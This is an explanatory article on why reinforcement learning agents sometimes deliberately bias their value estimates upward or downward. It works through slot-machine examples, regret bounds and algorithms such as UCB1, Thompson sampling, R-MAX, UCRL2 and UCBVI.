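# Deliberate optimism and pessimism in reinforcement learning, and when biased estimates serve an agent

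## What it means to bias an agent's estimates on purpose

In reinforcement learning, optimism and pessimism are techniques that make an agent act on estimates its designers have made too high or too low on purpose. The agent learns how to act from the rewards it receives, aiming for a high total reward. It may be a program that plays a board game, the controller of a robot or a rule that picks treatments for patients. It seldom knows in advance what its actions will bring, so it works from estimates. For a single choice, it provably does best when those estimates are as accurate as its evidence allows. In several of the tasks for which people use reinforcement learning, though, agents with biased estimates do better.

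### The task and its vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state (such as a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs), selects an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The standard mathematical model of this task is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action.

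Value is the total future reward expected under a given policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes the value of a state, which counts the reward from that state onwards, from the value of an action, which counts the reward when the agent first takes that action and then follows the policy. The agent's model is its estimate of the rewards and transition probabilities, so it is something like a simulator. Rawat warns that economists use the word "model" differently, to mean a specification of preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept.

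Suppose a gambler can play two slot machines, each of which pays one coin or nothing per play. Machine A has been played so often that its average payout is almost exactly known, at 0.55 coins per play. Machine B has never been played. Every average between 0 and 1 seems equally likely for it, so the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.50. The gambler always faces the same two machines, so there is only one state, and this kind of problem is called a bandit. The model is the pair of payout figures. "Always play A" is a policy, and its value over ten plays is 5.5 coins.

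Suppose that B really pays 0.70 coins per play on average. The best policy would then have earned 7 coins on average over the ten plays. The missing 1.5 coins are the gambler's regret, the reward lost compared with always acting optimally. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the comparison policy as one with access to the true decision process. The gambler lacks that access and so cannot calculate the regret while playing, but theorists can use it to judge the method from outside.

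### Calibrated beliefs and a single choice

A calibrated belief is a probability or expectation that matches what happens on average in the cases where someone holds it. For example, it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*). In symbols, if p(x) is the forecast in situation x, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every v the forecaster announces.

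Calibration is a weaker requirement than it may seem. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning is calibrated, but the forecast is useless for deciding what to do that day. Two calibrated forecasters can also give 60% and 30% for the same day without contradiction, because each figure is an average over a different group of days.

Calibration does justify taking the forecast at face value. Gopalan and Hu use the example of an umbrella, where carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without it is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) for carrying it and 0.9 × p for leaving it at home, so one should carry it whenever p is at least 0.1. If a forecaster shades the figures down, so that a true 15% becomes 5%, the listener leaves the umbrella at home and has an expected loss of 0.135 instead of 0.085.

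Gopalan and Hu prove the general statement for any choice with a yes-or-no outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, choosing the action that looks best under the forecast does at least as well on average as any other rule for turning forecasts into actions. The proof groups cases by forecast. In the group with forecast v, the event happens with frequency v, so the best action for probability v is also the best single action for the whole group. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) makes the same point, that a decision maker can trust a calibrated forecast as though it were the best possible one, even though calibration is a strictly weaker property.

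The harm from miscalibration varies a great deal. Gopalan and Hu show that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, trusting a miscalibrated forecaster lowers the average payoff by at most twice the average gap between forecast and frequency. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time and the forecaster always says 50%, a gap of 0.05. A listener betting on the coin has no reason to prefer heads, and one who calls tails wins 45% of the bets instead of 55%, a loss of 0.10. But if the forecasts are spread evenly from 5% to 100% and each is 5 points too high, the loss is at most about 0.0025, whatever the decision. A bias does harm only when it changes the listener's choice, and few of those forecasts are close to the point where the listener would switch actions.

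The same holds at the slot machines. Let the gambler have one play and no more. A is worth 0.55 and B is worth 0.50. An agent that overrates B by 0.03 still plays A and loses nothing, while an agent that overrates B by more than 0.05 plays B and loses 0.05 coins. Underrating B changes nothing at all. In one isolated choice, then, a bias either leaves the decision alone or makes it worse, since the accurate agent already takes the option with the highest expected reward. "Expected" here means as the evidence has it. B may really pay 0.70, and then the agent that overrated it was lucky, but across all the new machines about which one knows this little, that agent comes out 0.05 behind per play. (A second play would change the sum, because the result of the first could guide it.)

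An agent that wants to guard against the worst case does not need to bias its forecasts toward pessimism if they are decision calibrated, meaning that they are right on average within each group of situations where the same action looks best. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that, with such forecasts, choosing the action that looks best under the forecast is also the best worst-case policy among all policies that rely on the forecast.

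So far "estimate" has covered two kinds of number. "B will pay on the next play with probability 0.50" is about an event, and can be checked against a run of similar cases. As an estimate of B's average payout, 0.50 is a point estimate of value, one number in place of a spread of possible averages. A machine that had paid on 5,000 of 10,000 plays would have the same point estimate but almost no spread. As Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* points out, a point estimate discards this uncertainty. When it is a plain sample average, the true value of a given action falls short of it about half the time, even with plenty of data. The biases of reinforcement learning mostly shift point estimates of value, by an amount that depends on the spread the point estimate leaves out. Whether the shifted number is still a belief is a separate question.

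### The puzzle

Three families of methods bias their estimates anyway, and do better for it.

An agent that learns while it acts has to explore, and many such agents do this by overestimating the value of the options they have tried least. This principle is called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". Murphy reports that, with well-constructed optimistic estimates, it comes close to the lowest achievable regret in many kinds of bandit problem.

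In offline reinforcement learning, the agent gets a fixed log of past decisions and cannot try anything out. Here its estimates are biased downward instead of upward. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes pessimism in the face of uncertainty as the generic recipe for making decisions from fixed data.

A robust planner considers a set of models it cannot rule out and picks the action whose worst result across the set is best. Simeone shows that if the set contains the true model with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the chosen action is worth no less than its worst-case value.

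All of this is consistent with the theorem about single choices. The theorem assumes one isolated decision, a calibrated forecast and the goal of maximizing average payoff, and each family drops at least one of these assumptions.

Agents' estimates are often biased by accident. Suppose an agent plays ten machines ten times each, and all of them pay 0.50. About 85% of the time, the machine with the best record will show an average of 0.70 or more. An agent that takes this average at face value overrates that machine, although each of the ten averages was an unbiased estimate. No one chose the size of the error, and the agent has no record of it.

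A deliberate bias has a known direction and follows a rule. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) express optimism, pessimism and neutrality in one formula. The agent scores each option by its sample average plus α/√n, where n is the number of times the option appears in the data, and takes the option with the highest score. A positive α gives a bonus for uncertainty and a negative α gives a penalty. When α is zero, the agent is greedy and takes the option with the highest sample average. With a suitable α, the score becomes a confidence bound, which the true value has only a small, stated probability of exceeding (or of falling below, if α is negative).

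If B has paid on two of four plays, then with α = 0.2 it scores 0.50 + 0.2/2 = 0.60 and beats A, whose long record makes its own bonus negligible. With α = −0.2, B scores 0.40. After a hundred plays at the same average, the positive bonus has shrunk to 0.02, B scores 0.52, and even the optimistic agent returns to A. Subtracting the bonus always recovers the unshifted average of 0.50. *DROP* (2024) describes optimism and pessimism as opposing concepts, each with its own advantages and disadvantages. In this formula, they differ only in the sign of α.

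### Where a bias can sit

The shift need not happen in the agent's final scores. Designers have put it in four places.

- The rule for choosing. The stored estimates stay as the data left them, and the agent adds its bonus or subtracts its penalty only at the moment of choice.
- The model. The agent works out a range for every reward and transition probability, and then plans as if the most favourable model within those ranges were true. A pessimist plans in an unfavourable one.
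- The stored value. The estimates that the agent learns, updates and reuses are themselves too high or too low.
- The reward. The agent receives an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Murphy gives 1/√N as a typical amount, where N is the number of earlier visits to the state.

When the gambler makes a single choice between the two machines, it doesn't matter where the bias is added. Adding 0.10 to B's score, planning with a payout rate of 0.60 for B, storing a value of 0.60 for B and paying the gambler 0.10 extra for playing B all lead to the same play. The four methods can lead to different behavior once there are several states. If machine B is in another room, three doors away, a bonus that exists only in the rule for choosing has no effect until the gambler is standing in front of B. A bonus in the reward or in the model counts toward the value of every room on the way, so an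 agent that plans ahead will walk to B to collect it.

### Better by what standard

Whether a bias helps depends on what counts as doing well, and three standards recur.

The first standard is average reward under a prior. The agent or its designer assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and the best method is the one with the highest expected total reward averaged over all of them. Under the even prior for machine B, an agent with a single play should choose A, because its expected reward is 0.55 and B's is 0.50. The best policy by this standard is called Bayes-optimal, and Murphy describes it as exploring exactly as much as is worthwhile, with no bonus added. However, it requires a prior and can be calculated exactly only for small or special problems.

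The gambler can judge each choice by its worst-case reward, which requires only a list of the possible worlds, not a prior over them. B might pay nothing, while A pays 0.55, so A is again the better choice, by a much wider margin. Worst-case regret also counts missed opportunities. Playing A forgoes 0.45 if B turns out to pay every time, and playing B forgoes 0.55 if it never pays, so A is still better, but only slightly.

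Judging by long-run regret can reverse this conclusion. If B pays 0.70, a gambler who never tries it loses 0.15 coins a play, which adds up to 150 coins after a thousand plays and 300 after two thousand. Murphy writes that theoretical work mainly studies how fast regret grows with time. For decision processes small enough to list every state, the best achievable worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of steps. Four times as many steps therefore bring only twice the regret, and the loss per step shrinks towards zero. A policy that always plays A cannot match that, because B may be better, in which case the loss per step never falls.

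The standard used to compare the biases can even determine whether one is better than another. Xiao and colleagues compared optimistic, pessimistic and neutral agents on fixed data by their worst-case regret. All of them were within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, provided that the shift in their estimates was no larger than the width of the confidence bounds. In individual cases, however, the same agents behave very differently. If the data contain many trials of a good option and very few of the bad ones, the pessimist chooses the good option and the optimist chooses a bad one. If only bad options were tried often, the pessimist chooses one of those, and the optimist finds a good option that was rarely tried.

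## Upper confidence bounds: overrating the options tried least

An agent that learns while it acts collects its own data, so an error in its estimates can change which data it gets next. Suppose two slot machines pay one coin with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. A greedy agent tries each machine once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average. With probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, the better machine fails on its trial and the worse one pays. The better machine's average is then 0, and the worse machine's average can never fall that far because it has already paid once. The agent therefore never returns to the better machine, and earns 0.3 fewer coins per play, on average, than it would there.

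This one accident adds 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.018 coins per play to the agent's expected regret. That comes to at least 18 coins after 1,000 plays and 1,800 after 100,000, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of plays.

If the agent overrates a machine, it plays that machine and the results correct the estimate, but if it underrates a machine, it stays away and the estimate never changes. Calibrated beliefs do not prevent this. An agent that starts with an even prior over each machine's payout rate would, after the same unlucky trials, estimate 1/3 for the better machine and 2/3 for the worse one. Those are the right estimates given its prior and its data. But as the agent keeps playing the worse machine, its estimate for that machine settles near 0.6. In more than nine such cases out of ten, that estimate never drops below 1/3, so the agent never returns to the better machine.

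*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out when a greedy agent that knows something about how the payoffs are related will get stuck. The danger comes from a decoy, the paper's term for a false account of the machines that gives an inferior machine's payoff correctly but makes that machine the best. In the example, "the machines pay 0.3 and 0.6" is a decoy, and an agent that plays only the 0.6 machine will never see anything that contradicts it. If the agent knew that the two payout rates add up to 1.5, there would be no decoy, because learning that one machine pays 0.6 would reveal that the other pays 0.9.

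For problems with finitely many possible accounts, Slivkins and colleagues proved that the greedy agent's regret grows more slowly than time if there is no decoy. If there is one, regret grows in proportion to time for some starting data. They found decoys in almost all instances of several standard bandit problems. Greedy agents can do well when the situation varies enough from one round to the next, since the variation provides some exploration. The probability of getting stuck may also be very small, so a greedy agent can look fine in a short experiment.

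### From Lai and Robbins to UCB1

In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed that an agent with two machines play each one at times fixed in advance, spaced further and further apart, and otherwise play the machine with the higher average reward so far. This guarantees the best long-run average reward, but the schedule does not depend on the results. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) asked how little exploration an agent needs.

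They considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of plays n, whatever the payout rates. In the long run, any such rule must play each inferior machine at least about (ln n)/I times. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly a player can distinguish the inferior machine's payoffs from the best machine's by observing them. For payout rates of 0.6 and 0.9, I is about 0.31. Over 100,000 plays, the formula gives about 37 plays of the worse machine and a regret of about 11 coins.

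Lai and Robbins also gave a rule that reaches this limit. The agent considers the machines in rotation, comparing an upper confidence bound for the machine whose turn it is with the plain estimated mean of the current leader. It plays the machine if the bound is at least as high, and the leader otherwise. Lai later showed in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that rules based on upper confidence bounds are optimal in the long run, both for fixed payout rates and on average under a prior.

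These early bounds were hard to compute, and the guarantees held only in the limit. The version that most people now learn first is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It works for any payoffs between 0 and 1. The agent plays every machine once, and after that it always plays the machine with the highest index:

index = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

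Here, t is the total number of plays so far and n is the number of plays of that machine. Like the α/√n bonus described earlier, this one shrinks as the agent plays the machine. But it also grows slowly while the agent plays other machines, so the agent never abandons a machine for good.

Suppose machine A has averaged 0.55 over 100 plays and machine B has averaged 0.25 over 4, so t = 104. A's index is 0.55 + 0.305 = 0.855, and B's is 0.25 + 1.524 = 1.774. The agent plays B, although B's record is much worse. If B's average stays at 0.25, the agent keeps playing it until it has about 26 plays, when both indices are close to 0.86 and A moves ahead. If B really pays 0.25, those 22 extra plays cost 6.6 coins compared with playing A. But a machine that really pays 0.70 would have a record this bad after four plays about 8% of the time, and the greedy agent would never find out that it was better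 than A.

No machine pays more than 1, so B's index is too high to be an average payoff. As an upper bound, it is correct but uninformative. It still works for comparing the machines, and lowering it to 1 would lead to the same choice.

### Why the bonus works

The size of the bonus comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. For n independent payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls below the true mean by c or more is at most exp(−2nc²), and the same limit applies to the probability that it exceeds the mean by c or more. When c = √(2 ln t / n), this limit equals 1/t⁴.

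Suppose every machine's average is within one bonus of its true mean, and the agent has just chosen machine j. Let μ* be the true mean of the best machine and μⱼ the true mean of machine j.

- The best machine's index is at least μ*, because its average is too low by at most its bonus.
- Machine j's index is at least as high as the best machine's, because the agent chose j.
- Machine j's index is at most μⱼ plus twice its bonus, because its average is too high by at most one bonus and the index adds another.

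Together these give μ* ≤ μⱼ + 2 × (bonus of j), so the expected loss on the play is at most twice the bonus of the machine the agent chose. Playing that machine makes its bonus smaller, so the agent can't keep making large mistakes by playing it.

Let Δ be the gap between the best machine's mean and that of an inferior machine. Once the agent has played the inferior machine more than 8 (ln t)/Δ² times, twice its bonus is less than Δ, and the agent can choose it again only if one of the confidence bounds fails. Each of those plays loses Δ in expected reward, so the total loss is about 8 (ln t)/Δ. Failures of the bounds add only a constant. At time t there are at most t² combinations of play counts for the two machines, each with a failure probability of at most 2/t⁴, so the chance of a failure is at most 2/t². The proof uses a probability as small as 1/t⁴ so that the sum of these chances over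 all t is finite.

The full theorem states that after n plays the expected regret is at most

8 Σ (ln n)/Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

where the sums run over the inferior machines. For the machines that pay 0.9 and 0.6, this is about 186 coins after 1,000 plays and 308 after 100,000. The greedy agent's lock-out costs at least 18 and 1,800. The guarantee overtakes the greedy agent only after some 14,000 plays, so a designer with a short horizon gets little from it.

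The bound becomes useless as Δ approaches 0, but even an agent that always plays the worse machine loses only nΔ. With two machines, regret is at most the smaller of these two limits, which never exceeds roughly √(8n ln n). This is within a logarithmic factor of square-root growth, the best possible in the worst case.

Auer and colleagues also ran simulations on seven sets of machines, with 100 runs of 100,000 plays for each set. A variant called UCB1-TUNED did substantially better than UCB1 on nearly all of them. Its bonus depends on the machine's observed variance and is never more than about 35% of UCB1's. In the example with A and B, the indices become 0.66 and 0.79. The agent still tries B, but gives up on it after about 8 plays instead of 26. Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for this variant. The bonus they used in their proof for UCB1 is thus much larger than the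 one that did better in simulations.

The strongest competitor in those simulations, which did not inflate any estimate, usually played the machine with the best average and played a random machine with a small probability that declined in proportion to 1/t. When well tuned, this method did best on nearly every set. However, it requires a lower limit on the gap between the best machine and the runner-up to be known in advance, and its performance fell off quickly when the tuning was wrong. It also wasted plays when there were many poor machines, because it explored all of them equally. An agent can therefore explore without biased estimates, but the bonus directs exploration towards machines that might still be the best, without requiring the gaps to be known.

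Researchers have since used the index as a general argument for rewarding novelty. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the theoretical foundation for a method that trains language models to write longer and less repetitive reasoning. The method raised average results by 4.4% on tasks similar to those in training. The UCB1 theorem does not explain that gain, because it applies to repeated independent payoffs from each option, whereas this method's rewards depend on a text's length and the repeated phrases in it.

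### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is older than any of these rules and adds no bonus. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for assigning treatments in medical trials. The agent starts with a prior over the payout rates and updates it after every play. Before each play, it draws one set of payout rates from the posterior and chooses the machine with the highest rate.

Suppose the records are the same as before, with 55 payouts in 100 plays for A and 1 in 4 for B, and the prior is even. The posterior for A is narrow and centred on 0.55. The posterior for B has a mean of 0.33 but is wide enough that a draw for B exceeds a draw for A about 14% of the time. The agent therefore plays B with the same probability that it assigns to B being the better machine, whereas UCB1 would play B with certainty.

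A machine's draws average out to its posterior mean, so nothing pushes them upwards. Exploration comes from their spread. (The draw for the machine the agent ends up playing does tend to be above that machine's mean, because a high draw is what gets a machine chosen.)

Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) report in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* that the method stayed obscure until about 2010, when several studies found that it often matched or beat upper confidence bounds. Theorists have since proved comparable regret bounds for it. It was less clear why it balances exploring and exploiting so well, since Thompson did not derive it from any objective.

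Qu and colleagues show that, with two machines, each choice minimises the sum of two terms. One is the squared shortfall of the next play's expected reward from the expected value of the better machine, and it favours the greedy choice. The other is the next play's expected reward multiplied by a measure of the remaining doubt about which machine is better, and it favours giving up some reward. As the doubt disappears, so does the second term, and the agent becomes greedy. They also computed the policy that minimises the total of the squared expected losses over all plays, and in their simulations it had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling. Drawing from the posterior is a good way to explore, then, but not the best one. (The Bayes-optimal policy is a separate benchmark.)

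### When a bad option is the most informative

With ordinary slot machines, playing one machine reveals nothing about the others, so an agent has no reason to try a machine that cannot be the best. In many other problems, trying one option does reveal something about the others. The simplest case is a linear bandit, in which each option has a known list of features and its expected payoff is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are unknown but the same for all options, so every noisy payoff is evidence about the weights and therefore about every other option.

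Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, proved that in linear bandits no algorithm based on optimism or Thompson sampling, in the forms people use, reaches the best possible long-run rate on every problem. These algorithms' regret can exceed the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor. The counterexample has three options and two weights, whose true values are 1 and 0.

| Option | Features | Expected payoff | Loss per play |
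|---|---|---|---|
| Best | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Near-best | (1 − ε, 8αε) | 1 − ε | ε |

Here ε is a very small number, and α is a constant that sets the size of the agent's confidence region. The agent does not know the weights. If the second weight were above 1/(8α) instead of 0, the near-best option would be the better choice, so the agent has to rule out such values.

It can do so in two ways. Playing the bad option measures the second weight directly. With noise of variance 1, telling 0 from 1/(8α) with enough confidence takes about 128α² ln n plays over a horizon of n. Each play adds 1 to the regret, for a total of about 128α² ln n, which is the best achievable rate when ε is small. It can also compare the near-best option with the best one. Their payoffs differ by only ε, so this takes on the order of (ln n)/ε² plays, each adding ε to the regret. The total is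 then on the order of (ln n)/ε, which grows as ε shrinks.

An optimistic agent incurs the larger loss. After about 4α ln n plays of the bad option, even its most favourable plausible payoff is below 1, while the best option's index is at least 1 as long as the confidence region contains the truth, so the agent stops playing the bad option. With α = 2, it has then made only about 8 ln n of the 512 ln n plays needed to settle the question, and it has to get the rest of its evidence from the near-best option. Thompson sampling fails for much the same reason, since draws that rank the bad option first soon become extremely rare.

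Both methods correctly rate the bad option as bad. But an option's bonus depends on how uncertain its own payoff is, not on what playing it would reveal about the other options. Lattimore and Szepesvári give another example that shows how much that information can matter. With options (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.999, 0.002) and the same true weights, the best achievable regret is about 8 ln n. Removing the option that pays nothing raises it to about 2,000 ln n.

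The result requires the confidence region to contain the true weights with high probability and be no larger than the standard one. Without any restriction, a designer could obtain any behaviour by choosing a strange enough region. The result also concerns the limit of very long horizons on a fixed problem. Optimism and Thompson sampling both remain close to optimal in linear bandits when judged by worst-case regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári argue that this measure hides the flaw, though they grant that one may question how relevant the long-run limit is in practice. Their algorithm reaches the optimal rate by estimating the gaps, calculating how often to play each option and following that plan. If the estimates later look wrong, it discards all its data and falls back on upper confidence bounds. They call the algorithm "extraordinarily naive" and suggest building on methods that measure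 information directly.

### Information-directed sampling

One such method already existed. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed that an agent choose, at each step, the action or random mix of actions with the lowest value of

(expected regret of this play)² / (expected information gained about which action is best)

The agent calculates both quantities from its posterior. The information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs about which action is best. Entropy measures how spread out those beliefs are. An action can therefore be worth taking for what it reveals about other actions, even if the agent knows the action's own payoff is poor.

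Suppose one of eight machines, chosen at random, pays a coin on every play and the other seven never pay. A ninth machine never pays either, but playing it reveals the good machine's number. Trying one of the eight has an expected regret of 7/8 and yields 0.54 bits of information, so the ratio of squared regret to information is 1.41. Playing the ninth has a regret of 1 and yields 3 bits, for a ratio of 0.33. The information-directed agent therefore plays the ninth machine once and then collects a coin on every play. An optimistic agent gives the ninth machine no bonus because its payoff is certain, and Thompson sampling never chooses it because it is not the best machine in any world the agent might sample. Both try the eight machines one after another and lose 3.5 coins on average.

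If the ratio never exceeds some number Γ, the expected regret over T plays is at most √(ΓHT), where H is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best. The bound holds because the agent cannot expect to gain more than H in information about the best action and, as in the proof for UCB1, can lose much on a play only if it also learns much. In simulations on standard bandit problems, Russo and Van Roy found that their method outperformed both upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling. However, the information gain can be hard to compute when there are many actions. The rule also looks only one step ahead, because the full planning problem is usually too large to solve.

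That original rule does not by itself guarantee the best long-run rate. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) changed the measure of information to reflect the calculation that determines the best achievable regret in a linear bandit. The modified rule reaches the optimal long-run rate and is nearly optimal in the worst case over finite horizons. In the paper's experiments, it was competitive with upper confidence bounds early on and could be significantly better over long runs.

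In *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*, Bian and Tan (2024) developed a family of methods that need less computation. Their index, like the information ratio, divides an option's squared estimated gap by a measure of its uncertainty. These methods do significantly better than standard linear ones on Lattimore and Szepesvári's example. One of them still estimates the gaps by comparing the options' upper confidence bounds.

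## Planning in a model that is better than the evidence supports

When an agent chooses among slot machines, a bonus only has to make an untried machine look better than the others. When actions also lead to new states, most of an untried action's value may come from later states the agent has never seen. The agent then has to be optimistic about where its actions lead as well as about their immediate rewards. Designers therefore give it a model of its environment that is better than the evidence supports. The agent plans as if this model were true and corrects it as results come in.

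### R-MAX

The simplest version is *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002). Its agent starts with a complete model in which every action in every state brings the highest possible reward.

1. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. An action with fewer than m tries is "unknown", and the designer chooses m.
2. In the model, an unknown action leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward on every step, forever.
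3. When an action reaches m tries, the agent replaces this invented entry with the average reward and the transition frequencies it has observed.
4. The agent computes the best policy for the new model and follows it.

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward counts for 0.9 of its amount if it comes one step later, 0.81 if two steps later, and so on. A steady reward of r per step is then worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r. The agent is in a room with a door it has never tried. Staying in the room gives a reward of 0.2 per step, so it has a value of 2. The highest possible reward is 1 per step, so the model gives the door a value of 10, and the agent goes through it.

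Suppose m is 5, and the door gives no reward and returns the agent to the room. Each try forgoes a reward of 0.2, so five tries lose 1.0. After four failures the door's value in the model is still 10, because R-MAX doesn't use the results until it has all five. After the fifth, the value drops to 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the agent stays in the room from then on. If the door instead gives a reward of 0.5 each time, its value settles at 5, and the agent gains 0.3 on every later step. Four of those steps gain 1.2, which is more than the 1.0 lost in five unrewarded tries.

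With planning, optimism about a door can affect the agent's choices many steps away. Each unrewarded step on the way multiplies the door's value by 0.9, so a door behind 15 such steps still looks worth 2.06, slightly more than staying, and the agent sets off. If that door is worthless and returns the agent to its starting point, five trips forgo 16 units of reward, compared with 1 if the door were a single step away.

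With S states and A actions, the agent tries unknown actions at most S × A × m times before its model contains no invented values. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that R-MAX reaches a near-optimal average reward in polynomial time. But it uses its data poorly, since it learns nothing from the first m − 1 tries of an action in a given state. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, translate its guarantee into regret that grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps. The best possible rate is √T. Over a million steps, these rates give regrets of 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

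### UCRL2

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, an algorithm that reaches the √T rate by using every observation at once. For each action in each state, the agent keeps the average reward and transition frequencies, with a margin of error around them that narrows with more tries. The models that lie within all the margins form a confidence set, which contains the true model with high probability. The agent looks for the model in this set whose best policy earns the most, and follows that policy. It searches again whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

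The argument for UCB1 also applies to whole models. If the set of models contains the true one, the highest return predicted by any model in the set is at least the return of the best policy in the real environment. The agent's regret is therefore at most the difference between that prediction and the return its policy actually gets. When the difference is large, the agent collects data that shrink it.

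Up to logarithmic factors, UCRL2's regret is at most

D × S × √(A × T)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions per state and T the number of steps. D is the diameter of the environment: from any state, some policy reaches any other state within D steps on average. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(D × S × A × T). The two expressions differ by a factor of √(D × S). With 100 states and a diameter of 25, UCRL2's guarantee is thus 50 times the theoretical limit.

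### Posterior sampling, and why optimism adds up

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning applies Thompson sampling to whole environments. At the start of each episode (a run of fixed length), the agent draws one model from its posterior, computes the best policy for that model and follows it until the episode ends. Malcolm Strens proposed the method in 2000. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) gave it a regret bound, one of the first for an algorithm that does not rely on optimism.

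In tests on RiverSwim, a chain of six states, posterior sampling had much lower regret than UCRL2. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds, and the left end gives a small reward. Swimming right often fails, but the right end gives a far larger reward. Over 10,000 steps, posterior sampling had a total regret of about 106 and UCRL2 about 3,640. When the environment reset every 20 steps, the figures were 69 and 1,260. In randomly generated environments, posterior sampling had between a sixth and a fifteenth of UCRL2's regret.

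UCRL2's wide confidence margins are part of the reason. An environment the size of RiverSwim has only 12 state-action pairs. After 1,000 steps at a 5% error level, the confidence set still allows any transition probabilities for a pair unless the agent has tried it more than 200 times.

Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for a deeper reason. They used a chain of N states with two actions, left and right, and episodes of N steps. Only the policy of going right at every step has a positive expected reward, and inefficient exploration needs on the order of 2^N episodes to find it. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds on chains of 2 to 100 states, for up to ten million episodes, and recorded how long the average regret per episode took to fall to 0.1. This learning time grew roughly as N⁵ for UCRL2 and N³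 for posterior sampling, so doubling the chain's length multiplies it by about 32 for UCRL2 and about 8 for posterior sampling. Posterior sampling found the best policy with every seed at every length.

Their explanation is that UCRL2 sets its margins for each state and action separately and then assumes the best about all of them at once. In one example, an action leads to one of many states with equal probability, and each state gives its own reward. Say there are 100 such states, and the agent has visited each often enough to know its reward to within about 0.1. An optimistic agent raises all 100 reward estimates by 0.1, which raises its estimate of the action's value by 0.1 too. But if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all 100 are too low is about one in 10³⁰. The errors mostly cancel, so the real uncertainty about the action's value is only about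 0.01. The optimistic agent's margin is ten times that, and this factor of ten is the square root of the number of states.

UCRL2's excess optimism also builds up over an episode, because it assumes a lucky transition at every step, even though an agent that has already had one has less to gain from another. A model drawn from the posterior avoids both problems, since some of its entries are too high and others too low.

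Osband and Van Roy tried narrowing the margins by multiplying them by factors as small as 0.01. This sometimes improved the results, but learning time still grew at the same rate with N, and with the narrowest margins some runs never found the best policy.

Osband and Van Roy also proved that posterior sampling's regret is at most about twice the regret bound for any optimistic algorithm with the usual kind of proof. That comparison uses average regret under the agent's prior, whereas the optimists' guarantees hold for each environment separately, so it gives little assurance for an agent with a badly chosen prior. The chain results are somewhat reassuring, because the chains were deliberately hard and quite unlike typical draws from the prior. Osband and Van Roy caution that small environments whose states can be listed are not a reasonable model of most problems of interest.

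### UCBVI: a bonus on the value

Osband and Van Roy suspected that an optimistic algorithm as efficient as posterior sampling would take too much computation to run. In the same year, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) presented an optimistic algorithm that needs about as much computation as planning in a known environment. For long enough runs, its worst-case regret is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The excess in UCRL2 therefore comes from the shape of its confidence set, and an optimistic algorithm can avoid it.

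Their algorithm, UCBVI, builds on value iteration, which computes values backwards from the last step of an episode. For each action, UCBVI calculates

reward + average estimated value of the next state + bonus

and caps the result at H, the number of steps in an episode, because no step pays more than 1. The value of the next state already includes the bonuses for later steps. In the simpler of two versions, the bonus is 7HL/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and L is a logarithmic term, ln(5SAT/δ), with δ the allowed probability of failure.

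For long runs, this version has regret of order H√(SAT), while UCRL2's corresponding bound is HS√(AT). The new bound is smaller by a factor of √S because this version puts the margin of error around an action's value, which is one number, instead of around the S probabilities of where the action leads. The second version sets the bonus by how much the estimated values of the possible next states vary. Its regret is of order √(HSAT), the lowest possible, when T is at least H³S³A and there are at least H state-action pairs. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20-step episodes, the condition on T requires at least 40 million steps.

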